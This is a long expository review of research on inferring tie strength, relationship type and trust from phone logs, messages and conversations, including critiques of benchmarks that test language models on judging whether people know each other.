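With all of these features, more contact raises a person's predicted closeness and silence lowers it. Wiese, Min and colleagues (2015) tested whether this is justified in *You Never Call, You Never Write*. Highly cited papers had used the amount of communication as a direct measure of tie strength, which Wiese and colleagues believed nobody had validated. They collected call and text logs from 36 people and compared them with what the same people said about their relationships.

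Frequent or long communication usually indicated a strong tie, but classifying ties as strong or weak from the logs still produced many errors. The same group had reported around 91% accuracy in a technical report a year earlier, according to Dwarakanath and colleagues, and then concluded from a closer look at the results that "a lack of communication does not necessarily indicate a weak tie". Both findings can be true, because accuracy can stay high even when a model misses many strong ties.

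*Evolving the Ecosystem of Personal Behavioral Data* (Wiese et al., 2017) describes the follow-up interviews, in which participants gave several reasons for having few calls or messages with someone close. Some saw the person face to face all the time, as with their own child. Others had been close before moving away and still felt close, although they communicated less. Some felt they ought to be close to a parent or grandparent, even though they were seldom in touch. Others mainly used another channel, such as Skype, which the study did not cover.

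Only the Skype calls are missing data in the usual sense, and another log would supply them. Location records might reveal the child who lives in the same house. The friend from before the move is harder to detect, because the two may have little contact of any kind. The model may not be wrong about the grandparent, since the participant may have given a high rating out of duty. But duty may be enough for an emergency contact, since many people would want a hospital to ring their mother whether or not they enjoy talking to her.

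Errors in the other direction also occurred, because some participants communicated a lot with people they did not consider close. But the main lesson for an assistant is that frequent contact is stronger evidence of closeness than infrequent contact is of its absence. Forty messages in a week are some reason to think that Hanna is close to somebody, but two messages in a year are hardly any reason to think that she isn't, since her college friend and the neighbour with her spare key both write about that often.

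### How many strong ties a model misses

Dwarakanath and colleagues ran a small study but reported unusually clearly which errors their model made. For a month in 2015, they recorded calls, texts and incoming WhatsApp and Threema messages, mainly from colleagues and students at a German university, and obtained usable data on 249 contacts of eight people. Participants answered four questions about each contact, including one about borrowing money, on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers added up the answers and set the threshold for a strong tie at 320 out of 400, which gave 72 strong ties and 177 weak ones.

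They report an F-score, which combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-score is high only if precision and recall are both high. For strong ties, the results were as follows.

| Data the model used | Accuracy | F-score for strong ties |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and messages | 75.8% | 58.6% |
| Calls only | 76.0% | 53.1% |
| Messages only | 74.6% | 38.2% |

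Accuracy barely changes from row to row, but the F-score falls by twenty points. With messages alone, the model found 33% of the strong ties, compared with 64% when it also had the call data. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because labeling every contact weak would already be right 71% of the time. Dwarakanath and colleagues also tried to identify the 38 very strong ties. The full model was 80.1% accurate on that task, worse than the 84.7% from labeling every contact weak.

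The full model's F-score and recall imply a precision of roughly 55% for strong ties, in a sample where 29% of contacts were strong ties. The researchers deliberately chose a mix of strong and weak ties, and a whole address book would contain a smaller share of strong ones. If one contact in twenty were a strong tie, the same model's precision would be about 14%, using the formula from the first section.

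Dwarakanath and colleagues had in mind a program that could respond to calls while a man called Bob is at the cinema. It would tell a co-worker that Bob is busy, but tell a close friend where he is. At a precision of 55%, nearly half of the people who could learn Bob's location this way would be people he had not rated as strong ties.

### Sorting contacts into family, friends and colleagues

Other phone studies predict the type of relationship between two people, which is easier to ask about than closeness. Reinhardt and colleagues had 19 Android users, all in their twenties and mostly students, label 1,895 contacts after three to four weeks of recording. Their best model classified contacts as family, colleagues or others with 86.8% accuracy. With five categories, accuracy fell to about 58%.

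Family members were difficult to classify. They made up only 6% of the contacts, and when Reinhardt and colleagues left the categories in their natural proportions, the five-category model labelled most family members as friends. Such errors lower a model's accuracy only slightly, but they would be a serious failure for an assistant looking for next of kin.

Kqiku and Reinhardt repeated the study in early 2021 with instant messages added, collecting data from 25 participants for about four weeks. Messaging apps don't normally share such data, so the researchers used an Android accessibility service that lets a program read the screen. Their best model sorted contacts into family, friends, colleagues and acquaintances with an F-score of 79.4%. That figure comes from the 15 participants who supplied messenger data, and several details of the method give reason to doubt it.

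The first is how Kqiku and Reinhardt balanced the categories. Their 15 participants had labelled 684 acquaintances but only 249 family members, so the researchers used SMOTE to add artificial contacts to the smaller categories. SMOTE takes a real contact, picks one of the five most similar contacts in the same category, and creates a new contact whose features lie between those of the two. This can help a model learn about a rare category, but researchers should do it only in the training data, after setting the test contacts aside.

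Kqiku and Reinhardt applied SMOTE before cross-validation, so their tests included artificial contacts. The detailed results of one run cover 2,734 contacts, but participants had labelled only 1,484. About 46% of the test cases were therefore artificial, rising to 64% in the family category. The training data could also contain artificial contacts that SMOTE had derived from a real contact in the test, which would make that contact easier to classify. The score on real contacts alone is therefore probably lower than 79.4%, but the published figures don't show by how much. Kqiku and Reinhardt mention that a hold-out test gave similar results, but this supports their score only if they set the test contacts aside before balancing. The 86.8% from 2015 has the same weakness, whereas Dwarakanath and colleagues balanced only their training data.

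Kqiku and Reinhardt give F-scores for recognising family of 77.8% in their own data and 68.5% in the study by Dwarakanath and colleagues. This comparison is also misleading, because it greatly overstates how well the older model recognised family. The 68.5% figure is the average of the older paper's scores for recognising family members (48.3%) and everyone else (88.7%).

The choice of participants made more difference than instant messages did. Without messenger data, the model had an F-score of 78.1% for the 15 participants and 67.7% for all 25. Kqiku and Reinhardt suggest that the other ten had more varied backgrounds. In *Machine learning for phone-based relationship estimation*, Liu, Nicholas and colleagues (2019) also found that models trained only on younger people, the group university researchers find easiest to recruit, did poorly on the wider population. An assistant tested on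 students might make more mistakes for older people, who are also more likely to need someone to call for help.

Even a perfect version of these models would put Hanna's sister and cousin in the same category, so the category would not help her assistant distinguish between them. Forcing each contact into one category can also hide a strong tie. Dwarakanath and colleagues let participants choose several labels, and contacts who were both colleagues and friends had an average tie strength of 360 out of 400, compared with 251 for all contacts. A model could correctly label such a person a "colleague", but an assistant that then ranked colleagues below family might overlook one of the people the user feels closest to.

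### Finding a partner in a phone log

Volume works better for identifying a romantic partner. Mayer and Mutchler (2013) collected phone metadata from volunteers for *MetaPhone*. In preliminary results that relied only on counting calls and texts, the partner was the most-called number for over 60% of participants who had a partner, and the most-texted number for over 70%.

For an assistant, the same figures mean that the most-called number belongs to someone else in up to four cases out of ten. That person may well be a parent, a colleague or a child, and the assistant can't tell from the call count which users these cases involve.

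The assistant would also need to know whether its user has a partner. As in Backstrom and Kleinberg's study of Facebook, this was the harder problem. Mayer and Mutchler took participants' relationship status from their Facebook profiles and trained a model to predict it from patterns of calls and texts. The model classified each participant by comparison with the five others whose patterns were most similar. It could recognise about six in ten of those in a relationship while misclassifying few single people. Recognising over eight in ten meant misclassifying a third of single people.

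Suppose an assistant used the second setting for 100 people, half of whom have a partner. It would conclude that about 57 of them do, 40 correctly and 17 incorrectly. If it then chose the most-texted number, it would be right for about 28 of the 40. So of the 57 people it notified as somebody's partner, only about half would be. (This treats the two kinds of error as independent, which they may not be.)

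### How well people know their own messaging

So far, participants' own answers have served as the ground truth. But people may be poor judges of their own communication, so when a log and a rating disagree, the rating might be wrong. Olya Hakobyan and Hanna Drimalla of Bielefeld University let people compare their beliefs about their WhatsApp chats with the metadata. Nienhaus reports in *WhatsApp data show* (2026) that many misjudged how fast they replied and how much of the conversation was theirs. Some thought they answered too slowly, and others thought they always wrote more than everyone else. Many revised their estimates after seeing charts of their own data.

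In a 2009 study, Eagle, Pentland and Lazer compared phone data with participants' own reports of how much time they spent near each other. The reports differed from the data depending on how recent and how memorable the meetings were.

Both findings are about behaviour, which a phone can record more accurately than its owner can remember it. A log has no such advantage for closeness, which is a feeling. If Hanna believes that she and her college friend write every month and the log shows two messages in a year, she is wrong about the messages but may be right that she feels close to her friend. The objection does apply to surveys that use remembered frequency of contact to measure tie strength. It also affects what an assistant should ask its user. The assistant can find out whom Hanna talks to most more accurately from the log than by asking her, but only she can say whom it should call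 if something happens to her.

### What adding channels can fix

In 2013, two years before the paper on call and text logs came out, Jason Wiese called such logs "an okay start" in an online discussion hosted by IGERT (2013), an American graduate training programme. He expected each further source, such as email or instant messages, to keep helping. In Kqiku and Reinhardt's study, instant messages raised the F-score by only 1.4 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict him, because removing a channel also removed every contact who appeared on no other channel, so the model never had to classify those people.

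| Channel removed | Contacts lost from the test | F-score for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% |
| Instant messages | 108 | 78.1% |
| SMS | 98 | 77.6% |
| Calls | 313 | 77.5% |
| Email | 623 | 67.1% |

If somebody talks to her mother only on WhatsApp, a model without WhatsApp data will miss her mother, but this is not counted as a mistake in the table's 78.1%. The large drop for email may partly result from the same procedure, because people who appear only in an email account are probably easy to recognise as colleagues or acquaintances, and removing them leaves the harder cases.

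The lost contacts add up to 1,142 of 1,484, so 77% of contacts appeared on only one channel. Reinhardt and colleagues found a similar share in 2015, 73%, with only 1% of contacts using all four channels. This weakens the hope that people who talk a lot on one channel will also talk on others. For most contacts in these samples, a program with access to the wrong channel would have seen nothing. Adding channels therefore does more to reduce missed trust than the 1.4 points suggest.

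Collecting and cleaning this data is also laborious. Wiese and colleagues found that participants used very different communication tools, so requiring any particular one would have reduced the number of participants. Many people also had several entries for the same contact. The researchers had to merge these by hand, and they removed businesses by hand too. An assistant that fails to connect a friend's phone number with her email address will treat one close friend as two casual acquaintances. An assistant that can read messages may find such matches more easily, but if it merges the wrong entries, it will attribute one person's calls to another.

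Group chats cause a related problem. Kqiku and Reinhardt's app could record a group's name but not its other members, and working out whom a message was meant for would have required reading the messages. If a family talks only in one group chat, the counts for its individual members might be close to zero.

Detecting meetings in person requires other data, such as location. Liu and colleagues combined phone logs with location and demographic information and raised the F-score for predicting people's roles, such as friend or family member, from 0.62 to 0.68, a useful gain that still leaves many errors. Location data could reveal that a user shares a home with someone they never need to call, but it is also ambiguous. In an apartment building, a user's phone may spend every night within a few metres of the neighbours' phones, even if the user trusts only one neighbour with a key.

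More data can even make it harder to identify close contacts who rarely call or write. If Hanna's assistant gains access to her work email and the office chat, her manager's total may rise from forty messages a week to two hundred, while her college friend's total stays the same. Any method that ranks people by their share of Hanna's communication will then rank the friend lower, although the friendship hasn't changed. A model could avoid some of this by comparing colleagues only with colleagues, but it would still have almost no data on the friend.

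Longer records would help with people who write rarely. Wiese noted in 2013 that most call logs went back only six months, and the studies by Reinhardt, Kqiku and their colleagues recorded about four weeks. If the neighbour's two messages a year came at random times, four weeks of records would have about a one in seven chance of containing either one. Kqiku and Reinhardt asked participants to label only the people they had been in contact with during the study, so a neighbour who stayed silent that month would not have been labelled.

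## Language models judging relationships from conversations

Most of the models described so far had to learn from rated or labelled relationships. A general language model can judge a relationship from a conversation without seeing any worked examples, which researchers call zero-shot use.

A language model can also read what people wrote. One of the neighbour's rare messages to Hanna might be "I've still got your key, ring me any time, day or night", while her last three hundred messages with her former partner might be about who keeps the sofa. But anyone who writes to Hanna can then influence the assistant's judgment through their wording, and some people may do so on purpose.

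A language model can describe trust in words, which can be more specific than a score. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) gave four models five successive conversations between an invented professor and a prospective doctoral student, and asked how much the two trusted each other in terms of willingness, competence and safety. After the student missed a second deadline without asking for help, GPT-4o described the trust as strained. It said the professor's view of the student's competence had suffered, but both were still willing to continue. An assistant could use a distinction like this because whom a person trusts depends on what they need from others.

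However, the professor and the student are fictional, so nobody can check the answer against what either of them felt. The dialogue also made the task easy, since the professor openly questioned the student's ability. Even so, GPT-4o's first answer credited the professor with advice about methodology that he had never given. A detailed explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model's judgment is right.

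### Detecting trust in single sentences

Researchers were trying to detect trust in text before general language models could do so. In *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020) used the ten dimensions that Deri and colleagues had collected, which include trust, support, power and conflict. Online workers read 8,691 sentences from Reddit, film scripts and emails from the company Enron, and ticked the dimensions each sentence conveyed. Three workers judged each sentence, and a dimension counted as present if at least two ticked it. Choi and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each dimension.

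The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sentence that conveys a given dimension, such as trust, above a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the Reddit sentences, the best classifiers reached 0.98 for romance, 0.85 for support and 0.80 for trust. Only identity, the sense of belonging to the same group, was harder to detect than trust. The classifier for trust relied mainly on positive words, expressions of empathy, and words about friends and help, all of which a swindler might also use.

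Choi and colleagues also tested whether messages reveal the nature of a whole relationship. Players of an online game had described their ties to people they followed on Twitter by picking up to three of the ten dimensions, and the classifiers had to predict each player's first choice from the messages between the two. The classifiers did best on conflict and status, with AUCs above 0.8, followed by power, support and romance, above 0.7. Trust was not among these five, although players chose it often. People who trust each other may rarely write sentences that sound like trust to an outsider. Predictions stopped improving once a pair had exchanged about 20 messages.

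### Friends or strangers in twenty seconds

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on a simpler question: whether two people had met before. The study used studio recordings of 96 pairs, 48 who already knew each other and 48 who were strangers. Each pair was playing an ice-breaker game in which they discussed a choice, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. The models received 20 seconds of the conversation as a transcript, audio, or video with sound. About 90 people per format judged the same clips, with each person judging a third of them.

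Everyone in the recordings discussed the same kind of question, so the pairs had little reason to mention shared memories or ask each other where they were from. Girard and colleagues chose this design so that models would have to judge how people interacted rather than what they talked about. A real message archive is full of topic cues, such as relatives' names, old jokes and holiday plans, so *FriendBench* understates what a model could learn from one. But the task is also easier than the assistant's, because nearly everyone in Hanna's contacts has met her, and her assistant has to distinguish between people who would all count as "familiar".

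Girard and colleagues tested 14 models from seven companies. The benchmark has 26 entries because they tested several models in more than one format or with different reasoning settings.

| Share of pairs judged correctly | Transcript | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote of the human raters | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Average individual rater | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |

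The best model and the human majority did not differ by a statistically reliable amount in any comparison, and with transcripts neither did better than chance. The best of the nine text entries was GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 got 52.1%. GPT-4o mini was probably lucky. If nine people guessed all 96 pairs by tossing coins, the best score would average between 57% and 58%.

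Sound helped, but only three entries, all versions of Google's Gemini, did reliably better than chance. Two used audio and one used video. People also improved when they could see the speakers, by about 4.5 points for individual raters, while the best model score stayed the same. An assistant that mainly reads messages is closest to the transcript condition, where performance drops most when the topic doesn't reveal the relationship.

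### Discrimination and response bias

The best audio model, a version of Gemini Pro, recognised 45 of the 48 pairs of strangers (93.8%) but only 19 of the 48 familiar pairs (39.6%). From the same audio, the human majority recognised 62.5% of strangers and 64.6% of familiar pairs. Accuracy mixes discrimination (how well a judge can tell the two groups apart) with response bias (how strongly the judge favours one answer regardless of the evidence), so Girard and colleagues separated the two to compare the model with the human majority.

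Write H for the share of familiar pairs that a judge calls familiar, and F for the share of stranger pairs that the judge calls familiar by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The statistic d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination and is 0 for a judge who can't tell the groups apart. The statistic c measures response bias, and is 0 for a judge who favours neither answer and positive for one who leans towards "stranger".

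Girard and colleagues added 0.5 to the number of "familiar" answers and 1 to the number of pairs, because shares of 0% or 100% would otherwise give infinite values. For the best audio model, H is then 19.5/49, or 0.40, and F is 3.5/49, or 0.07. The corresponding z values are −0.26 and −1.47, which give a d′ of 1.21 and a c of 0.86. The human majority had a d′ of 0.68 and a c of −0.03.

On audio, the model seems to have told the groups apart better than the human majority did, but it lost much of this advantage by answering "stranger" too often. If the normal-curve assumption holds, a judge with the same d′ and no bias would be right about 73% of the time instead of 67%. A designer who knew about the bias could correct for it by requiring less evidence for a "familiar" answer.

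The bias differs greatly between models. Most text models tended to answer "stranger", and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised only 14.6% of familiar pairs. Mistral Large tended to answer "familiar", recognising 87.5% of familiar pairs and 12.5% of strangers. Voxtral, a small audio model, labelled every pair familiar. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 81.2% of familiar pairs and 45.8% of strangers, roughly the reverse of Gemini Pro's results on the same audio.

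| Model and format | Accuracy | Familiar pairs recognised | Strangers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, audio | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, audio | 63.5% | 81.2% | 45.8% |
| Voxtral, audio | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, transcript | 52.1% | 14.6% | 89.6% |
| Mistral Large, transcript | 50.0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Replacing one Gemini model with the other in an assistant would hardly change its accuracy, but its typical mistake would change from missing that people know each other to taking strangers for acquaintances. Girard and colleagues doubt that the lean towards "stranger" comes from most people in the world being strangers to each other, because models that had learned this fact should all lean the same way. They used only one prompt per format, so different wording might also shift the bias.

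People and models tended to do worse on the same pairs. For audio, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.58 among pairs of the same kind, where 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was identical for both. An outsider's check might therefore help least on the pairs that the model most often gets wrong.

### Longer conversations and more specific relationships

Other tests leave topic cues in the conversations. *Are they lovers or friends?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 1,147 dialogues from American and Korean films. For each dialogue, annotators listed the relationships that seemed highly likely and those that the dialogue ruled out. GPT-4o's most common answer across five attempts was one of the highly likely relationships for 79% of the English dialogues and 69% of the Korean ones.

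These figures are probably higher than they would be for private messages. Screenwriters need the audience to work out who the characters are, and Kim and colleagues accepted almost four relationships per dialogue as highly likely. Even so, GPT-4o gave a relationship that the annotators had ruled out in about 11% of the English cases. In one Korean dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a shop assistant and a customer as mother and child, and it raised no objection when asked whether one should give the other their home address.

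In *Who Are They to Each Other?*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on real conversations of up to five minutes from the same collection of recordings that *FriendBench* uses. Of the 607 conversations, 441 were between people who knew each other, so a model that always answered "familiar" would be right 72.7% of the time.

| Input | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | always answer "familiar" | 72.7% |
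| Transcript | GPT-5 mini, asked once | 67.7% |
| Transcript | GPT-5 mini, best multi-agent method | 71.2% |
| Audio | GPT-audio-1.5, asked once | 69.9% |
| Audio | GPT-audio-1.5, best multi-agent method | 74.0% |
| Audio and transcript | GPT-audio-1.5, asked once | 62.3% |
| Audio and transcript | GPT-audio-1.5, best multi-agent method | 75.0% |

In the multi-agent methods, several copies of a model debate the answer or compete to give the most convincing one. The best of these methods correctly classified 14 more of the 607 conversations than always answering "familiar" would, a small gain that took several times as much computation.

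The conversations did help the models tell familiar pairs from strangers. Guan and colleagues also report the average of the F-scores for the two groups, which is about 42% for always answering "familiar" and 60.4% for GPT-5 mini asked once. These scores imply that GPT-5 mini recognised about 76% of the familiar pairs and 45% of the strangers. That corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.6, about half that of the best audio model in *FriendBench*. GPT-5 mini was therefore biased towards answering "familiar", whereas most of the text models in *FriendBench* were biased towards "stranger".

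Guan and colleagues then asked what kind of relationship the familiar pairs had. Always answering "friends" would have been right 61.9% of the time, and no method in the study beat this. GPT-5 mini, when asked once, was right 42.6% of the time. It correctly labelled 62.6% of the friends, 25.5% of the romantic partners, 13.3% of the coworkers and 2.0% of the family pairs (two of 102 conversations). Its F-score for family was 3.8%, compared with 48.3% for the phone-log model of Dwarakanath and colleagues, which was trained on labelled contacts.

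The models may have identified family relationships better than their scores indicate. They could choose from nine categories, including "siblings" and "parent/child", but the test set put all relatives in a single family category. Guan and colleagues don't say whether "siblings" counted as a correct answer for a family pair, but their scores suggest it didn't. One gets the average F-score they report for transcripts, 11.3%, only by dividing the total for the four categories in the test set by ten, which includes six labels that applied to none of these pairs. Some of GPT-5 mini's mistakes may therefore have been correct answers that were more specific than the label.

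Larger models and longer reasoning did not help. On transcripts, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether people knew each other 65.7% of the time, and 62.2% at its highest reasoning setting, both below GPT-5 mini. At that setting, its accuracy on the kind of relationship also fell, from 41.4% to 25.5%. Kim and colleagues likewise found little benefit from reasoning in their film dialogues. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends on combining many faint clues from across a conversation, and that long chains of deduction don't help with this. Another possibility is that GPT-5.4 answered "stranger" more often with more reasoning, which would lower its accuracy because 73% of pairs are familiar, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

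People found these conversations difficult too. Guan and colleagues had 27 native English speakers judge a sample of 50. Always answering "familiar" would have been right 74% of the time. Individuals were right 70.6% of the time from transcripts and 72.2% when they also heard the audio, and they often disagreed with one another. From transcripts, they named the kind of relationship correctly in only 29.6% of cases. Five minutes of conversation may not tell an outsider very much. An assistant with years of messages has much more evidence, but it wouldn't necessarily use it well.

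### What training adds

The results for audio suggest that general models miss available evidence. In *DyShip*, Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the sound of conversations from the same collection, without the words. They cut the training speech into five-second pieces and turned each piece into a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at different pitches changes over time. A neural network then learned to estimate from each picture whether the speakers knew each other. To judge a whole conversation, Sturges and colleagues averaged the network's estimates, giving longer utterances more weight.

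This classifier correctly judged 87.8% of 607 test conversations, apparently the same ones that Guan and colleagues used. It was trained on almost 42,000 labelled conversations between about 3,100 pairs, none of whom appeared in the test. Zero-shot use avoids this kind of training, but the training needs to be done only once and requires no ratings from the person whose assistant later uses the classifier.

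The 87.8% accuracy is uncertain for two reasons. First, the 607 conversations came from only 55 pairs, about eleven per pair. If the classifier tends to be right or wrong about all of a pair's conversations, the test has closer to 55 independent cases than 607, and the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 77% to 94%. Second, the classifier may have learned features of the recordings that are unrelated to relationships. Girard and colleagues had equal numbers of familiar and stranger pairs from each recording site, so a classifier could not use a site's background noise to tell them apart. Sturges and colleagues describe no such precaution.

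They also trained classifiers to detect whether two speakers were related. The best single classifier was right 85.2% of the time, only slightly better than always answering "not related", which would be right about 83% of the time because only 102 of the conversations were between relatives. Averaging the estimates of all five types of classifier raised the accuracy to 89.0%. None of these classifiers estimates how close two people are.

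### Judging each side separately

The labels "familiar" and "family" apply equally to both people in a relationship, but one may trust the other more or have more power. In *PIVOTS-Bench*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked models how each of two people in a video sees the other. The benchmark has 191 videos and uses six scales from −2 to +2, including how equal or hierarchical, intense, pleasant and lasting the relationship is. Random guessing would give the right score 20% of the time.

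The benchmark combines videos from Social-IQ 2.0, an earlier dataset, with videos from YouTube. GPT-5 gave the right score for 56.9% of the judgments in the first set and 58.9% in the second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 47.7% and 54.7%. Both models did best on power, where GPT-5 reached 65.1% and 73.7%. If this ability carried over to messages, it could help an assistant recognise that the forty messages from Hanna's manager reflect a difference in rank rather than a close friendship.

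Comparing these scores with random guessing probably makes the models look better on power than they are. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 30.0% over the six scales on the YouTube videos but scored 72.0% on power, almost as high as GPT-5. The most likely explanation is that most of these videos have the same power score, so a model could do well by always giving that score.

GPT-5 also had an advantage over the other models because it drafted the scores they were all compared with. Members of the research team checked the drafts and changed 25.3% of the scores, but Zhang and colleagues warn that GPT-5's results may still be inflated. The final scores are also outsiders' opinions of how one person sees another, not that person's own answers, so a model that matched them perfectly might still be wrong about whom Hanna trusts.

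Zhang and colleagues replaced words such as "father" and "boss" with neutral placeholders in the videos' conversations, then gave the conversations to a larger Qwen model as text. Its average score fell by only 2.5 points on one set and 4.2 on the other, so the model was evidently using other clues too. This matters for an assistant because people rarely state their relationship in messages to someone they know well.

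### How much confidence is justified

An assistant could avoid some mistakes by asking its user whenever it is unsure. This requires its confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. *FriendBench* required each model to state its confidence from 0 to 1 with every answer. The prompt described 0.5 as "moderately confident", although a 50% chance of being right on a question with two answers is no better than guessing. Anyone who reads these numbers as probabilities could therefore be misled.

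Girard and colleagues stress that they measured how well the models tell familiar pairs from strangers, not how well calibrated the models would be in practice. The bias they found would make calibration difficult. Gemini Pro called 22 of the 96 audio pairs familiar and was right about 19 (86%). It called the other 74 strangers and was right about 45 (61%). Its confidence should therefore be much higher when it answers "familiar".

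When a model calls a pair familiar, the right level of confidence in that judgment depends on the base rate of familiar pairs. With the mix in Guan and colleagues' test set, 94% of the pairs the model called familiar would actually be familiar. If only one pair in twenty were familiar, that figure would fall to 25% for the same model with the same error rates. An assistant can't tell from the conversation itself which situation applies, so it would need a separate estimate of how many of its user's contacts belong to the group it is looking for.

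Kim and colleagues ran each model five times per dialogue to find its usual answer, not to measure how sure it was. Comparing repeated answers would reveal some unstable judgments, but agreement between them is not a reliable sign of confidence, because strong bias also produces agreement. Voxtral called every audio pair familiar, and half of those answers were wrong.

### Tests on private messages

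The most useful test for an assistant's designers would compare a language model's judgments of closeness or trust, based on people's private messages, with those people's own ratings. No such test seems to have been published. In the studies of real conversations, participants talked in front of recording equipment, and only the Twitter players in Choi and colleagues' study were asked how they felt about the other person. The studies also don't cover the most recent language models, which may do better.

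The nearest equivalent is a study of expertise at work. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models more than seven years of messages from a company's Slack. For each person, the models listed skills and topics mentioned in the messages and estimated how well the person knew them. Twenty-seven of the people then rated their own knowledge of the listed terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates. Because they rated only listed terms, a skill that no model had noticed did not count as an error.

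The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and half of its estimates were within 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by 28 points, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o by about 33. Watanabe and Ishimaru don't compare these errors with a simple guess. If the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would be off by 25 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than that, and the other three models did worse. The real ratings may have been less evenly spread, which would make the simple guess harder to beat.

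The participants had written between 3 and 10,819 messages each. Estimates were poor for people who had written very few, but errors were, surprisingly, about as large for prolific writers as for moderate ones. Watanabe and Ishimaru point out that many work messages are acknowledgements, small talk or scheduling, and that people know things they never mention in chat. Both explanations would also apply to trust. Hanna and her sister may write mostly about train times, and Hanna may never have written to anyone that she would want her sister at the hospital.

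## How far closeness stands in for trust

Most of the models described so far predict how close two people are, or what kind of relationship they have. Hanna's assistant needs to know whom she trusts, so these predictions help only if people usually trust those they are close to. When people rate their own contacts, closeness and trust go together. The link looks less dependable when researchers watch what people do with money, ask whom they actually confide in, or question both people in a relationship.

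### Ratings of closeness and trust

In their Facebook study, Gilbert and Karahalios asked participants how they would feel about asking each friend to lend them $100 or more. The answers correlated at 0.69 with participants' ratings of how strong each relationship was. The study's model also fitted the loan answers about as well as the strength ratings. Across the study's other questions, the results depended heavily on what was asked.

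| Question about the friend | Correlation with strength | Correlation with the loan question |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a loan of $100 or more | 0.69 | – |
| Help with finding a job | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Being upset if the friend "unfriended" them | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Bringing the friend along to another site | 0.70 | 0.55 |

People rely on friends for both loans and help finding a job, but the answers about the two were only loosely related. A friend may have savings but no useful contacts, or the reverse. A single trust score for each friend would therefore have predicted at least one of the two answers poorly.

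Trapp, Wählisch and Schiller (2012), in *Bridge the Gap*, found an even stronger link between closeness and trust. They paid Android users to install an app that read their call and message logs and asked them to rate 20 of the people in them. Participants said on a five-point scale whether they felt close to each person, would trust the person with sensitive information, and trusted that the person wanted the best for them. Across 188 participants' ratings of 3,331 contacts, closeness correlated at 0.80 with trust about sensitive information and at 0.75 with trust in the person's good intentions. The researchers concluded that closeness and trust are largely interchangeable.

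There is similar evidence about sharing personal information. In *Are you close with me? are you nearby?*, Wiese, Kelley and colleagues (2011) asked people about their relationships with their friends and how willing they would be to share information such as their location with each one. Closeness was the best predictor of willingness to share. This supports using closeness as a stand-in for trust in at least one kind of social delegation, although people's answers were again hypothetical.

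The correlations may be too high because participants answered all the questions about a contact in quick succession and on the same scale. In the Facebook study, participants had about six seconds for each answer, so a general impression of a friend could easily carry over from one slider to the next. Some people also give everyone high ratings, which raises the correlation when researchers pool all participants' answers.

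Careless or inconsistent answers have the opposite effect. Write a and b for the reliability of the two ratings, meaning how well each would correlate with itself if participants gave it twice. If the inconsistencies are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

If both ratings had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation of 0.69 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.86. Neither study reports how consistent its participants were, so it isn't clear which of the two distortions is larger.

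Even with a correlation of 0.69, closeness is an imprecise guide to which friends participants felt most comfortable asking for a loan. If both ratings followed a normal curve, only about 46% of the closest tenth of friends would also be in the top tenth for comfort. For someone with 153 Facebook friends, that is about seven out of 15. A correlation of 0.80 would raise the share to about 56%. These percentages are rough because the real ratings were bunched together, but they suggest that an assistant that chose a user's closest contacts would often miss some of the people the user trusted most.

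### Trust with real money

Bapna, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Strength of Ties in Online Social Networks*, measured trust by what people did with money. They had Facebook friends play the investment game, in which one player (the sender) gets $10 and decides how much of it to send to the other (the receiver). The researchers triple this amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the sender sends x and the receiver returns y, then

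sender's payoff = 10 − x + y

receiver's payoff = 3x − y

A sender who sends all $10 ends up with $15 if the receiver splits the $30 equally, and with nothing if the receiver keeps it all. The amount sent is therefore the measure of trust.

Most of the players were students or friends they had invited. In pilot tests, players who knew each other well often agreed in advance on what to do. Bapna and colleagues made this harder by showing each sender three randomly chosen Facebook friends, with a separate $10 for each. The sender decided how much to send to each friend, and the computer then picked one of the three at random to finish the game.

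The researchers compared the amounts sent with three months of Facebook data. They counted the posts the two players wrote on each other's Walls, checked whether the two were tagged together in a photo, and calculated what share of the sender's friends were mutual friends. Across all senders, only Wall posts were statistically reliably associated with the amount sent. Together with control variables such as gender and number of friends, Wall posts accounted for 28% of the variation in the amounts (on a logarithmic scale). When mutual friends replaced Wall posts, the figure was 20%.

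Bapna and colleagues suspected that a Facebook friendship means something different to people with few Facebook friends than to people with many, so they divided senders and receivers at the median number of friends.

| Sender's friend list | Receiver's friend list | Average amount sent | Average number of mutual friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | $3.84 | 93 |
| Long | Short | $7.30 | 34 |
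| Short | Long | $7.70 | 64 |
| Short | Short | $7.35 | 33 |

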